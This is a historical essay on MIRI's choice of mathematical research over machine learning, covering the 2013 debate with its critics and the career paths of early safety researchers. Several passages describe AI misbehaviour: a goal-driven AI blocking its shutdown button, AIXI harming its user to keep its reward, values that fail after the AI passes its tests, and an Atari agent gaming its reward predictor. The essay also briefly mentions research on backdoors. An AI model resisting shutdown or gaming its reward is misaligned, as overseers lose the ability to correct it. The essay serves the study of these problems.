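The list included one course on machine learning and one on AI. Helm thought mainstream AI had many useful techniques but no general theory of intelligence, so after the AI course students would have to "go back to mathematics" and build their own methods. Deep learning appeared only at the end, among further subjects to look into. The list was still broader than MIRI's research, and someone who finished it would have known some machine learning. One reader with a computer science degree thought even this was more than the work required at that stage.

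MIRI was more certain that it needed mathematicians than about what mathematics they would do. Muehlhauser explained in the comments that most of the problems were still philosophical. He expected that solving them would require turning them into mathematics, so MIRI was looking for great mathematicians rather than great programmers. He had said this would probably need "new fundamental math", but he removed the word "fundamental" after a commenter replied that nobody could know that while the subject was so confused.

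MIRI later put the list on its own website, where it got more visits than the donations page. About a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it in 2013.

### Nate Soares

Soares is the clearest case of someone retraining to suit the agenda. He had degrees in computer science and economics, had worked as a programmer since 2008, and was working at Google in Seattle. He had won some regional mathematics competitions in high school but had not pursued the subject because he thought other skills would be more useful for saving the world.

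He read Yudkowsky's Sequences around the beginning of 2013. In August he began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics from textbooks on its list. Over the next 18 weeks he worked through seven textbooks, finishing five, and studied for a little under 500 hours while keeping his job. He also summarized two MIRI papers, including the one on the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop, with the option of staying if things went well. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein discover a result about agents that build successors. A few weeks later MIRI made him a research associate, about a year after he had first read the Sequences. He joined the staff full time in April 2014.

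This is hard to reconcile with the strong supply explanation. Soares was a programmer, and with 500 hours of study he could have learned a good deal of machine learning. He learned logic because the institute he wanted to help was working on logic, so the demand for theorists led him to become one. This was easier for him because he already enjoyed information theory and had spent some of his free time on the mathematical side of programming. He is also only one person, and exceptionally determined, and nobody counted the readers who bought the same textbooks and gave up.

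MIRI continued to look for people with this kind of training. In 2015 it opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, an online forum for technical discussion of its research problems, and reserved posting for people with a mathematical background. That June, Soares became MIRI's executive director.

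## The 2013 argument over mathematicians and machine learning researchers

On 27 October 2013, with two of that year's workshops still to come, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had often agreed among themselves that MIRI's strategy was bad. Karnofsky had called the meeting. He was co-CEO of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he said he had little background in the technical subjects.

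Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, was the only one of the five with machine learning expertise in the strict sense. He had done well in mathematics contests and helped organize SPARC. Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who knew something about AI but said Steinhardt knew the field better. Yudkowsky was self-taught, and Muehlhauser had spent much of his time at MIRI writing about strategy and interviewing experts.

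The transcript on Open Philanthropy's website is 62 pages long. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and said that the transcript was edited and partly paraphrased, so quotations from it may not be word for word.

### Whom to recruit

Muehlhauser told the critics that technical research attracted "higher-g thinkers", people with greater general intelligence, more easily than strategy research did. He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and to think about strategy. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

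Steinhardt called this a bit oversimplified. He said that people have different skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the problem. Muehlhauser's reason doesn't really resolve this objection, because it was about technical work versus strategy, and machine learning is technical work too. Someone who wanted the most capable technical people could therefore have looked in Steinhardt's department as well.

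Karnofsky described the choice as between trying to interest mathematicians in MIRI's work and "going after more academics in Jacob's field", and he favored the academics. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for any team that Yudkowsky could train himself, and that it had to become a field, like string theory. He therefore wanted MIRI to convince AI researchers that the danger was real, so that they would be careful and also work on the problem.

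This puzzled Muehlhauser, who thought of much of his daily work as engaging academics. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had just given a lecture at MIT. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that the disagreement was about which academics to engage, which Steinhardt described as "mathematicians vs. others".

Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about creating a field if he could see how humanity would survive it. He could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build one that wasn't Friendly five years earlier. He expected only about 10 per cent of the work to concern the AI's goals, and the other 90 per cent to go into building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that those goals survived its self-improvement. Muehlhauser added that people could use much of that knowledge to build any kind of general AI, so doing the work in public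 might be too dangerous.

If they were right, machine learning researchers were the people best placed to turn MIRI's results into something dangerous. That would be a reason to prefer mathematicians, independent of who was available. But neither man made that argument at the meeting.

### Why MIRI doubted academics

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed that most academics lack what they called cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem because it is important. Karnofsky thought this was the main obstacle, and that good researchers would do Friendly AI well if they took it up for any reason. Yudkowsky thought most academics also lacked about five other things.

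When the critics pressed Yudkowsky to give an example, he chose self-criticism. He said that people who work in computer security invent a scheme and then try to break it, but that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI hardly ever did this. They could look at AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, without noticing that it would kill its user to keep its own reward button pressed, he said. He remembered going through about ten failed ideas before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now also considered "crap", and said that other people didn't get through even the first ten.

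None of the critics accepted this. Steinhardt said his adviser yelled at him for not criticizing his own ideas enough, so at least his adviser had the skill. Karnofsky thought people say careless things about any subject they don't yet take seriously. Amodei objected that the argument was circular because all the examples came from Friendly AI, a field that barely existed. Steinhardt added that it would be stupid to compare Yudkowsky with a machine learning researcher by how well he could implement an algorithm, because Yudkowsky had never spent time on that skill. He thought it was just as unfair to judge newcomers by the proposals they made in their first 100 hours on Friendly AI.

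Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that perhaps he had not been especially self-critical and had simply assumed from the start that the problem was too hard for his first ideas to work. But he trusted his observation that almost nobody was making progress more than any theory of why. He also saw a precedent in the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology research and had tried to engage academics but, in his view, had failed.

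These doubts better explain why MIRI wanted its own team than why it wanted mathematicians on it, because a mathematician is no more likely than a machine learning researcher to choose a problem for its importance or to try to break a scheme for Friendly AI.

Another of Yudkowsky's beliefs did favor mathematicians. He thought he had to solve between 50 and 80 per cent of a problem before he could hand the rest to anyone else. Amodei thought MIRI could instead describe a problem in plain English and explain why it mattered, and academics would be smart enough to do the rest. Steinhardt agreed that academics could formalize problems for themselves, though he admitted that more of them would respond to an offer of a nearly finished paper. If Yudkowsky had to do most of the formalizing, MIRI could hand over only the kinds of problem he knew how to formalize, such as self-reference and decision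 theory. By Steinhardt's account, Yudkowsky had no practice in machine learning, so his own skills may have limited MIRI's choice of problems as much as the skills of the people it could recruit.

Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked again on 21 January 2014 (MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser said that AI researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away and then admit they had never thought much about it. He said they had not considered, for example, how fast the total hours spent on AI research were growing. Steinhardt defended the researchers, saying that people have a poor record of predicting distant events, so it makes sense to work on the next problem.

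He thought the researchers who did listen to MIRI mostly found decision theory irrelevant. He told Muehlhauser he had no idea how to persuade them otherwise, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant". So MIRI's agenda partly caused the shortage of machine learning researchers who wanted to work with it, which means the shortage can't fully explain the agenda.

### What MIRI's leaders knew about machine learning

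In October, Yudkowsky recalled a time when enthusiasts had loved neural networks because nobody understood them. Steinhardt said that neural networks were still around.

"They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked.

"What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around," Steinhardt answered.

Yudkowsky brought up deep belief networks, which learn features of their data one layer at a time, as something different from neural networks. Steinhardt replied that they were rebranded neural networks. Yudkowsky said that people now looked inside the networks to see what categories they were forming, and that the old mystique had gone. Steinhardt agreed. A generous reading is that Yudkowsky meant the mystique had lost, which fits his 2008 complaint about how people marketed neural networks. Even so, he treated the most successful part of the field as a replacement for neural networks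 when it consisted largely of them.

The revival was obvious by then. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues, describes breakthroughs in speech recognition and a Microsoft speech product based on deep learning. On one benchmark of spoken searches, deep networks made 16 to 23 per cent fewer errors than earlier systems. Deep learning had regular workshops at the leading machine learning conferences and a new conference of its own. A deep network had also won the main image recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin.

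MIRI had noticed some of this. Two months before the meeting, Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) that deep learning was popular and that it was hard to see how such systems reached their answers. He cited a recent machine learning textbook and a method for studying what a network has learned by finding the inputs that most strongly activate particular parts of it. He thanked Steinhardt and Yudkowsky for comments. But the post also introduced deep learning as "another popular machine learning technique", alongside neural networks, which is much the same mistake Yudkowsky made in October.

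Yudkowsky had also not heard of inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning close to his own interests. Steinhardt told him about systems that watch an expert drive a car or play a video game and infer the goals behind the expert's actions. "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm," Yudkowsky said. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn as much reward as it can, whereas in the inverse kind it starts from a person's actions and works out what reward the person seems to be pursuing.

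Suppose we don't know how much a driver dislikes each metre of smooth or bumpy road. The driver takes 300 metres of smooth road to avoid 100 metres of bumpy road, so they must dislike a bumpy metre at least three times as much as a smooth one. On another day they take 100 metres of bumpy road to avoid 500 metres of smooth road, so they dislike a bumpy metre at most five times as much. With enough choices like these, a program can narrow down how much the driver dislikes each kind of road and plan routes they would like.

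The idea dated from 2000, when *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the general problem. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave driving as an example of a task whose goals are hard to write down by hand. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) extended the approach to noisy records of how people really drive.

MIRI's own staff had written about a related method. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm described algorithms that learn a person's utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors, and suggested using neuroscience to predict when the errors would occur. So one of MIRI's two representatives at the meeting had already written about learning goals from behavior, while the person who set the technical agenda did not recognize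 the version Steinhardt described.

Yudkowsky almost immediately asked whether the method was less general in practice than it sounded. Steinhardt said that the programmers choose a family of possible utility functions in advance, and the program works out which one fits the driver. Yudkowsky then asked whether someone had already sorted the road into types, and said he would be very impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. Steinhardt confirmed that the types were supplied in advance. Abbeel and Ng likewise assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the designers already knew. A program like this can learn how much a driver dislikes bumps, but it won't discover that the driver is trying not to wake a sleeping child unless someone has listed that as a possibility. When Steinhardt mentioned that reinforcement learning had already played *Super Mario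 Bros.*, Yudkowsky replied that this was different from an AI with no prior knowledge of video games watching someone play and working out that the player wanted to survive.

His claims about some other methods were also well supported. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions, is usually easy to read. He observed that programs which combine many trees are harder to follow and need new tools. Steinhardt doubted that combining them made much difference, and pointed out that even one tree can be hard to understand if its questions are. Yudkowsky also said that when Bostrom asked him for help with a chapter on machine ethics, he had suggested that a bank's neural network might turn down people with black names even if the bank had hidden their race from it, because other information about them would be correlated with race. He said that something very similar had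 since happened. The chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also warned that a system for finding bombs in luggage would have to withstand people deliberately looking for its flaws.

Yudkowsky's view of statistical testing was more careful than Steinhardt had assumed. He said that if a thousand independent draws from the same barrel all succeeded, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives almost exactly this figure. If we start with no idea of the failure rate and see no failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or 1 in 1,002. But he did not trust the same figure for a draw from another barrel. Machine learning researchers know this problem well, since a model can do well on data like its training data and badly on other data.

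On this evidence, Yudkowsky understood the principles of machine learning but had not kept up with its results. At this meeting, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI wanted to work on a different design because it thought an AI built that way would be unsafe. Better results from neural networks could make such an AI seem closer without making it seem safer, so the gap in Yudkowsky's knowledge matters less than it would if MIRI had chosen theory because it expected machine learning to fail.

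### The shutdown button

The most revealing exchange about the agent framing began when Yudkowsky gave an example of a problem he would like people to work on, which was how to design an AI that can rewrite itself but has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button.

Steinhardt first turned this into a question about programs. A program could check an input every thousand steps or so and stop if it read a one. Yudkowsky found that uninteresting because any computer can be wired to stop. He was asking what an AI with a goal would do about being stopped.

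An AI whose utility is the height of a stack of red blocks might expect to stack 100 blocks if it keeps running and 40 if someone shuts it down now. It would then do better by stopping a hand that reaches for the shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested making the AI stack as many blocks as possible subject to a rule that it must shut down whenever a certain light goes on. But an AI that can see someone reaching for the light switch can stop them, and so get its 100 blocks without breaking the rule. Steinhardt agreed that it would do this.

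Steinhardt accepted that the problem was important but did not think it was the right one to work on yet. He also worried that Yudkowsky's term "rational agent" built in strong assumptions about what an AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that these were "very mainstream assumptions". Steinhardt asked if he meant classical decision theory, "because I think that's a bad framework for AI". Yudkowsky asked whether he thought so because no real machine can maximize utility. Steinhardt said that was one reason among others, and they did not discuss it further.

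They had argued over the same point earlier. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might begin as "a big soup of heuristics", a mixture of rules of thumb, and later turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. Steinhardt disagreed and correctly suspected that Amodei did too. Steinhardt thought this might be why they also disagreed about whether anyone could build a powerful AI that only answered questions. Yudkowsky expected that to take 50 years longer than building a Friendly AI, because he thought an AI without goals could not help its programmers design it.

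The critics' training in machine learning doesn't by itself explain their doubts about the agent framing, since much of the field used it too. Abbeel and Ng treated the expert driver as someone trying to maximize a reward, and Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, later called utility functions or their equivalents a central tool in most machine learning systems. Yudkowsky was therefore right that his assumptions were mainstream. Steinhardt still had a point, because a measure of success in training is weaker than a goal that the machine itself pursues. Programmers use a mathematical measure of errors to train a network that labels photographs, but the finished network doesn't make plans to reduce those errors.

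Steinhardt did not object to utility functions in general either. He said he was much more excited about a question he had heard from Paul Christiano than about the Löbian obstacle. The question was how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function it doesn't know at the start. So the only machine learning researcher in the discussion was recommending that MIRI work on a theoretical problem about an agent nobody could build.

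### Whether training caused the disagreement

The five people's positions don't match their training well. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the right people to recruit, but he had more mathematical training than Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser, neither of whom was a trained mathematician. Karnofsky agreed with Steinhardt about whom to recruit and had almost no technical background. Amodei came from biophysics. Karnofsky had also brought two people who already agreed with him about MIRI, so their agreement doesn't show that machine learning researchers in general would have objected.

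The positions match people's beliefs about AI much better than their backgrounds. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change when an AI became more intelligent than its makers. In his example, an AI can at first produce smiles only by making people happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. When it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous.

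Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would understand the world perfectly well. If an AI believes that things fall upwards, it makes bad predictions and experience corrects it, or as he put it, "reality bites back". Slightly wrong values don't lead to bad predictions, so he argued that nothing would correct them. Steinhardt thought that an AI would still need some concept of what people really want in order to predict what they do, though it might be only one of a thousand concepts in the machine. He granted that nothing would automatically connect that concept to the AI's actions.

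Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument has a reason to distrust experiments on weak systems, whatever their training. But training may have helped form people's beliefs. Steinhardt's expectation that fragile systems fail early is natural for someone who works with systems that learn from data. He said that the value of statistics came up in every argument he had with Yudkowsky, who protested, "I'm a flippin' Bayesian, man." Both men used probability, but Yudkowsky looked to it for a definition of ideal reasoning, while Steinhardt also trusted it to make a complicated system robust. Their dispute about AI may therefore stem partly from what each had spent years doing, though five people are too few to show how much.

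Nobody in the transcript, including MIRI's critics, proposed that it run experiments or train its own models. Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until there were better tools and researchers had "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". He and MIRI's leaders both reasoned from the lack of systems to study, but he recommended waiting, while they concluded that they should start on theory.

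In January Muehlhauser asked Steinhardt which problems he would steer talented people towards. Steinhardt named several:

- turning what people intuitively want from a system into a precise specification
- more flexible ways to prove that software meets a specification, including some that combine logic with probability
- the question of values, perhaps through moral philosophy
- principled ways of thinking about agents with limited computing power, though he expected ordinary AI research to solve this one
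- better tools for seeing how a learned system makes its predictions, which he agreed to when Muehlhauser raised the subject

Only the last of these was clearly a subject for machine learning experiments. Steinhardt wanted work that started from existing software and gradually became harder, but most of the work he wanted was still mathematics or philosophy. If the people at MIRI had been more like Steinhardt, their work in 2014 might have involved less decision theory and more program verification, but it would probably still have been mostly theoretical.

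Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to see inside AI systems. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Machine learning researchers could have investigated transparency, and an institute that employed some might have tried. But Yudkowsky did not think the extra effort would be enough. He thought transparency would help only if the nature of AI happened to make it easy, and he saw no great cause for hope in the field's history.

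### Keeping course

MIRI went ahead with workshops in November and December on the same subjects as in July. This counts against a pure supply explanation, because its leaders had already heard the case for other problems and disagreed. Steinhardt had known people at the institute since at least 2012, had commented on its draft about transparency, and told its leaders in person that they had chosen the wrong problems. He also said he would probably be happy to write up the problem he preferred. But listening to a critic takes less commitment than hiring one. MIRI had also adopted its strategy only six months earlier, so some of its persistence may have been ordinary reluctance to change plans.

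Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, was less committed to the agenda than Yudkowsky was. In January he told Steinhardt that program synthesis, in which software writes programs to meet a precise specification, might be more useful than decision theory, though he wasn't sure. He imagined an AI with a small core that people had proved correct, surrounded by parts that they had not. He was also willing to follow Steinhardt's advice and present MIRI's concerns as part of the ordinary problem of making autonomous systems trustworthy, but he worried that this would not get researchers to work on the things Yudkowsky considered useful. He also gave the weak supply explanation, almost in passing, when he said that MIRI would choose its own specialities "in part due to comparative advantage", meaning that it would do what it was relatively good at.

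MIRI later moved toward some of what the critics had advised. In 2015 Soares, answering questions online as So8res, said that the biggest difference from Muehlhauser's time would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* considered how a machine could learn what to value, a question close to the one Steinhardt had preferred to the Löbian obstacle. It discussed learning from labelled training data, the basic material of machine learning, and set out the open problems without training a system.

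## Machine learning researchers who joined, 2014–2017

Steinhardt was the only machine learning researcher at the October 2013 meeting, and he did not work on AI risk full time. Over the next three years, a small number of people with similar expertise made it their main work. Several of them had trained as theorists but turned to experiments, so their careers are a more direct test of the supply explanation than MIRI's hiring is.

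### How many there were

A person counts for a given year if they had machine learning expertise in the strict sense (graduate training, publications or paid research) and were working mostly on AI risk on 1 January. Doctoral students count if AI risk was the main subject of their research.

At the start of 2014, there was no clear case of a machine learning researcher working on AI safety. Nearly all the work that year took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, which together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher, and the Oxford staff came mostly from philosophy, mathematics and engineering. Sandberg and Christiano are borderline cases. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, which overlaps with machine learning. Christiano was already doing serious research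 on AI safety, but he was also a doctoral student with other work to finish.

The table shows the result of applying the rule, as of the start of 2017, to eleven people who were prominent in the field's turn towards machine learning. All those who had the expertise got it through graduate study or a research job.

| Person | Training | Start of 2014 | Start of 2017 | Counts in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
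| Paul Christiano | Mathematics; doctorate in statistical learning theory | Berkeley | Berkeley, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Mathematics and computer science; doctorate in reinforcement learning theory | Student | DeepMind | Yes |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate in statistics | Harvard | DeepMind | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student of Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Berkeley | Yes |
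| Jessica Taylor | Master's degree in computer science | Stanford | MIRI | Doubtful: unclear how much of the degree was machine learning |
| Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics | Stanford | OpenAI | Doubtful: had other work |
| Chris Olah | No degree | Independent | Google Brain | Doubtful: had other work |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student in machine learning | Stanford | Stanford | Doubtful: had other work |
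| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student of Stuart Russell | Student | Berkeley | Doubtful: had only just started |
| Shane Legg | Doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence | DeepMind | DeepMind | No: helped run the whole company |
| Daniel Dewey | Computer science; former software engineer | Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | No: no machine learning expertise |

Four of the nine cases are clear and five are doubtful. Amodei and Olah are among the doubtful cases because AI Impacts estimated that safety research at OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, involved only 0.5 to 1.5 full-time equivalent staff.

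The table is incomplete, so the true total was higher. DeepMind alone had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers by the end of 2016, most of them very recent arrivals, and only two are in the table. MIRI was still the largest group, with seven research fellows. Between a third and a half of the research effort at these four organizations was therefore at the three companies, up from almost none three years earlier. The field now included machine learning experts, but not many. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours later estimated that the whole field had about 30 researchers in 2017, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

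Spending grew faster than the number of people, reaching about $6.6 million in 2016, because a researcher who left a thinly funded charity for a company could cost roughly ten times as much.

### What the funders were short of

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, which would become the field's largest funder, noted in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that few researchers were dedicated to the problem and that very little of the attention it received came from people with substantial machine learning expertise.

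Yet when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, offered grants that year from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk, it received more than 300 applications asking for almost $100 million in total. The call also covered law, economics and the reliability of existing software, so applicants did not have to be worried about superintelligence. Still, the response suggests that at least some machine learning researchers would have joined if someone had asked and paid them. MIRI had not asked on anything like that scale, although it would have been asking before *Superintelligence* came out and before Musk's donation.

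Karnofsky and his colleagues looked for sceptics by asking to speak with 35 AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, and they spoke with 25. In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. A few well-known people whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably underrepresents sceptics. He thought the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to take up the subject, and he saw "fairly little intersection" between the staff of AI risk organizations and people experienced in mainstream AI.

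His remedy included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes to produce more people who knew both machine learning and the arguments about risk. By 2017 Dewey ran the foundation's work on AI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience of donors and activists that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills. For technical research, the foundation gave large grants to Russell and Bengio, whose students could start on safety problems early in their careers, and planned a fellowship for doctoral students. AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do, had no comparable existing field, and Dewey admitted that he was not sure how to build one.

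Like Muehlhauser's five steps of 2012, this recruitment started with finding people who had the ability and then interesting them in AI risk, but the ability was now machine learning instead of olympiad mathematics. In both cases the leaders decided what kind of work they wanted before they had the people to do it, as the demand explanation holds, although this time they wanted experimenters.

But the funder's idea of what was needed also came from somewhere. Its two main technical advisers were Amodei, by then a research scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt. These were the same two people Karnofsky had brought to meet MIRI. In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five research areas that they recommended:

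- getting algorithms to learn values instead of having programmers write them in
- getting a system to recognize when it might be badly wrong
- making its decisions easier for people to understand
- keeping its performance steady when its surroundings change
- improving the interfaces through which people use it

Every item on the new list concerns systems that learn from data. The list Steinhardt had given Muehlhauser in January 2014 was mostly mathematics and philosophy. He was still in the same field, but deep learning had advanced, and he wrote the new list with someone who worked on it professionally. If MIRI's problems reflected the abilities of the people who chose them, perhaps these did too. Karnofsky worried openly about an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers reinforced his views, and this was one reason he talked to people he didn't know.

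The shortage persisted in March 2018, when Leike, then at DeepMind, said in an interview that his team would gladly hire more people with machine learning doctorates but that too few of them were also excited about safety. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) also records his view that the gap in people was much larger than the gap in money. He thought a doctorate in logic would suit MIRI's agenda better, but that people with machine learning doctorates were much harder to find. Each organization noticed a shortage of the people its own plans required, which meant mathematicians for MIRI in 2012 and people who could train networks for DeepMind.

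### Two olympiad alumni

Christiano and Steinhardt, the two former olympiad contestants who organized SPARC, were both close to the rationalist community but chose doctorates in different areas. Steinhardt went into machine learning at Stanford. Christiano earned a mathematics degree at MIT and then joined the theory group in Berkeley's computer science department, according to his staff page at METR, an organization that tests AI models.

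By the end of 2013 Steinhardt and Christiano also differed over MIRI. Steinhardt had told its leaders that they were working on the wrong problems, while Christiano went to at least three of MIRI's workshops on logic and decision theory between September 2013 and May 2014. The weak supply explanation predicts this difference, since the two men had similar talents and worries but took up problems that suited their graduate training. But each may have chosen his doctorate to suit the problems he already liked.

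Christiano's field was statistical learning theory, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a biography on the site of a research training programme. This theory asks how many examples a program must see before anyone can rely on what it has learned. Suppose a program chooses among N possible rules and picks one that fits all *m* examples it has seen. A bad rule, one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, fits *m* independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*. The chance that any bad rule at all survives is therefore at most N times that. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have:

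*m* ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million possible rules, and ε and δ both set at 1 per cent, 1,843 examples are enough. That result is useful for a simple program. But a neural network with a million connections, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the formula then gives about 2.2 billion examples. Real networks of that size learn useful things from far fewer examples, and the formula cannot explain why.

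Christiano therefore had machine learning expertise under the counting rule, even though his doctoral field was a branch of mathematics. Leike's doctorate was also theoretical. Both were among the four clear cases in 2017, yet MIRI could have recruited either as a theorist and had invited both to its workshops.

Christiano's work changed because he came to believe that general AI might be "prosaic", built much as existing systems are. Ngo explains in *What just happened?* that this put Christiano at odds with two groups. One thought useful safety research was impossible until researchers knew more about what powerful AI would look like. The other thought an AI built from existing methods could not be made safe, and Ngo believes that MIRI used this as a reason to try to build its own AI. If both groups were wrong, researchers could start with the methods they had, and at OpenAI Christiano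 led the research on learning from human feedback.

Ngo objects that Christiano overlooked the possibility that engineers could build a powerful neural network without understanding intelligence, but theorists would still need to understand intelligence to make the network safe. On this view, believing in prosaic AI is no reason to give up theory.

In 2021, after running OpenAI's language model alignment team, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. When he later took a post at NIST, the American standards agency, it described the centre's aim as aligning future machine learning systems through theoretical research (NIST, 2024). The centre also started a project to test companies' models, which later became METR, so he had not given up on experiments altogether. One of his theoretical papers, dated 2025 in dblp's bibliography *Paul F. Christiano*, is about backdoors, where an attacker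 secretly changes a program so that it misbehaves on one particular input. The paper examines when a defender can recognize that input.

By 2021 Christiano knew how to run experiments on language models and had worked at one of the best places to do it, so a lack of skill or of systems to study cannot explain his return to theory. Jacob Hilton similarly went from MIRI's workshops on logic to machine learning at OpenAI and then to the Alignment Research Center, where he is a full-time researcher. But their theory was now about systems that learn, which fits both what they had come to believe about AI and what they had spent several years doing.

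### From AIXI to Atari

Leike's research changed more than Christiano's, because he started with AIXI, the most idealized agent of all, which no computer could run. He came across it in about 2012, when he was a master's student working on software verification and reading about AI risk online. He was excited that he could prove things about it. Nobody then knew how general AI would be built, so he wanted to work on something "more timeless", as he said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He moved to Australia to write a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, AIXI's inventor.

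He showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense. AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that are shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a badly chosen language, the shortest programs might describe worlds that severely punish any departure from a pointless routine. An AIXI using that language would follow the routine forever and never find out that stopping is harmless.

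Leike also worked with MIRI on a problem that arises when two AIXI agents meet. AIXI is designed for surroundings that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI itself, so the agent cannot form a correct picture of a world that contains another one. Leike and his collaborators described a variant that can. In June 2015 he spent three days at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, which Krakovna also attended. Within two years both were at DeepMind.

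Two results from DeepMind changed Leike's mind: a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with learning from reward, was promising. He switched even though, as he told the Future of Life Institute, his tools at the time were "very theoretical" and theory was his comparative advantage.

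His tools did not work on the new systems. He wanted results like the formula above for calculating how much data a network of a given size needs, but nobody had useful ones. The little theory that existed suggested that reinforcement learning should break down when combined with neural networks, but in practice it often worked. He could spend years trying to develop better theory, as many able people already had, or learn to use different tools.

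Leike's case is almost the reverse of the supply explanation. He had the skills of a theorist and had taken a post at the Future of Humanity Institute to do theory, but he left after about six months because he had come to think experiments were more valuable. Skill still mattered, since part of his reason was that theoretical progress on safety seemed harder "to me", as he told Wiblin and Harris, and he still wanted other people to attempt it. His training also kept him out of AI policy. When they asked whether he had considered it, he answered that his background was technical and that he knew nothing about international relations.

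Leike gave both interviews after the move, while working for the company whose results had persuaded him, and people tend to remember their career changes as more reasoned than they were. But the order of events supports his account, since the programs came before he changed employers and he did not go back to university in between.

Experiments also gave him a kind of result that he could not get from AIXI. In the human-feedback research, the reward predictor was a network trained on people's choices. When people stopped giving feedback partway through, the agent drifted into behaviour those choices had not covered, and the predictor kept giving confident but meaningless scores. In one Atari game, the agent was supposed to shoot spiders, but it learned to stand close to a spider, start to fire and turn away, because the predictor gave a high score to a shot that looked about to hit. The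 spider survived, so the agent could keep repeating this. The remedy was to have a person keep watching the agent and correcting it.

Yudkowsky had predicted this type of failure in general terms, with his example of an AI that fills the world with smiling faces. The experiment showed a specific cause and a remedy that worked, but not whether the remedy would work on a machine whose behaviour people can't judge. Leike made that his main problem, and his web page describes his goal as training AI to follow human intent on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate.

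### Employers and computers

The 2017 human-feedback paper had six authors: Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei. Christiano, Leike and Legg had worked on theory for their doctorates, Leike and Legg under Hutter, and Amodei's doctorate was in biophysics. At least four of the six had therefore not trained as deep learning experimenters, though the paper reported one of the field's most influential experiments.

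Companies made this possible partly by dividing the labour. DeepMind employed research engineers who were very good at building models and getting them to work, so people like Leike could spend their time thinking about the questions. He told Wiblin and Harris that a researcher had to be able to program but did not necessarily do much programming. MIRI had no such engineers in 2013, so a theorist there who wanted to try an experiment would have had to build it alone or find a volunteer.

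At the 2013 meeting, Amodei was a biophysicist who deferred to Steinhardt on AI, but within two years he was doing machine learning research at Baidu, where he gained his expertise. As Leike recalled, Amodei advised people who wondered whether they were suited to research to quickly build models from recent papers and see whether they enjoyed it. Leike would have told them to notice whether they got obsessed with puzzles that nobody could solve, and whether they could explain a new idea clearly. Each man's test favoured people rather like himself, so they would have hired different applicants if either had been solely in charge.

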